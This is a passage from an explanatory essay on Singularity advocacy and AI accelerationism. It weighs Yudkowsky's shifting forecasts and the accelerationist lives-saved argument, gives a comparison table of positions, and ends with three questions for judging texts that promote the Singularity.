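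*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at every stage of his career. The 2010 target doesn't quite count as one, because he presented it as a deadline for beating nanotechnology, not as the most likely date. But that nanotechnology still hasn't arrived, which is a reason to examine his present arguments closely rather than accept them on his authority. His change of mind is no reason to reject them, since people should change a plan when they find a mistake in it.

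### The case for speed

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen put their moral argument harshly in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, written earlier by a former member of the LessWrong community, makes a milder version of the same complaint. It says that 100,000 people die of preventable causes every day, and that fear of AI had made the community hostile to work that could save them.

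These deaths count against delay only if faster AI would prevent them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI would immediately end them all. Getting it a year earlier would then save about 18 million lives on average (100,000 a day × 365 days × 0.5). If hurrying also raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would kill an average of 80 million of the eight billion people alive. With these invented numbers, hurrying saves lives overall only if it adds less than about 0.23 percentage points to the risk. An accelerationist therefore has to argue both that the benefits are large and that hurrying adds very little danger.

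Accelerationism depends on predicting the outcome more than any other position here. People who want a particular drug approved faster can point to a trial, but accelerationists who want faster progress towards superintelligence have to rely on a forecast. They may also gain power from promising its benefits. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, connects utopian hopes of overcoming every natural limit with authoritarian politics and growing influence on governments. That is a reason to watch how accelerationists use their influence, but it doesn't refute their estimate of the benefits.

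| Person or group | Thinks it likely? | Wants it? | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson in 2008 | Possible, but probably centuries away | Shares many of its aims | Works on nearer problems |
| Cannon | Takes it seriously, claims no certainty | Not for its own sake | Advocates compassionate enhancement of humans |
| Wood | Could come within decades | Only a well-steered version | Campaigns for safety and regulation |
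| Anissimov | "Seemingly inevitable" if civilisation lasts | Yes | Promotes it and raises money to reduce risks |
| Yudkowsky in 1999 | Yes, if humanity survives | Yes, as soon as possible | Plans to build AI before nanotechnology |
| Yudkowsky in 2025 | Yes, unless governments stop it | Not with present methods | Campaigns for a ban |
| Accelerationists | Mostly yes | Yes, quickly | Oppose restrictions and invest in AI |

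### Reading a text that promotes the Singularity

A reader can put three questions to any such text:

1. Would the case survive without the prediction? Cross out every sentence that is true only if a Singularity comes, and see what is left.
2. Does it name what could go wrong? It should include harm from the technology it recommends, as well as harm from delay or from other people's inventions.
3. Does it ask anyone to do anything? A request to fund a trial or support a law gives the reader something to judge. A request to be excited doesn't.

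*The Plan to Singularity* does fairly well on the first question. Yudkowsky proposed that AI begin as a modest tool that helps programmers find errors, because that would make software cheaper and more reliable. This was a good idea whether or not a Singularity followed, and programmers now use AI in much this way. The plan also does well on the third question, since Yudkowsky used it to ask for programmers, donors and mailing list members.

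The plan does worse on the second. It warned that a war fought with nanotechnology could destroy all life on Earth, but treated AI mainly as the way to prevent that. Readers in 1999 could have asked what would happen if the AI went wrong, a question Yudkowsky took several more years to face fully.
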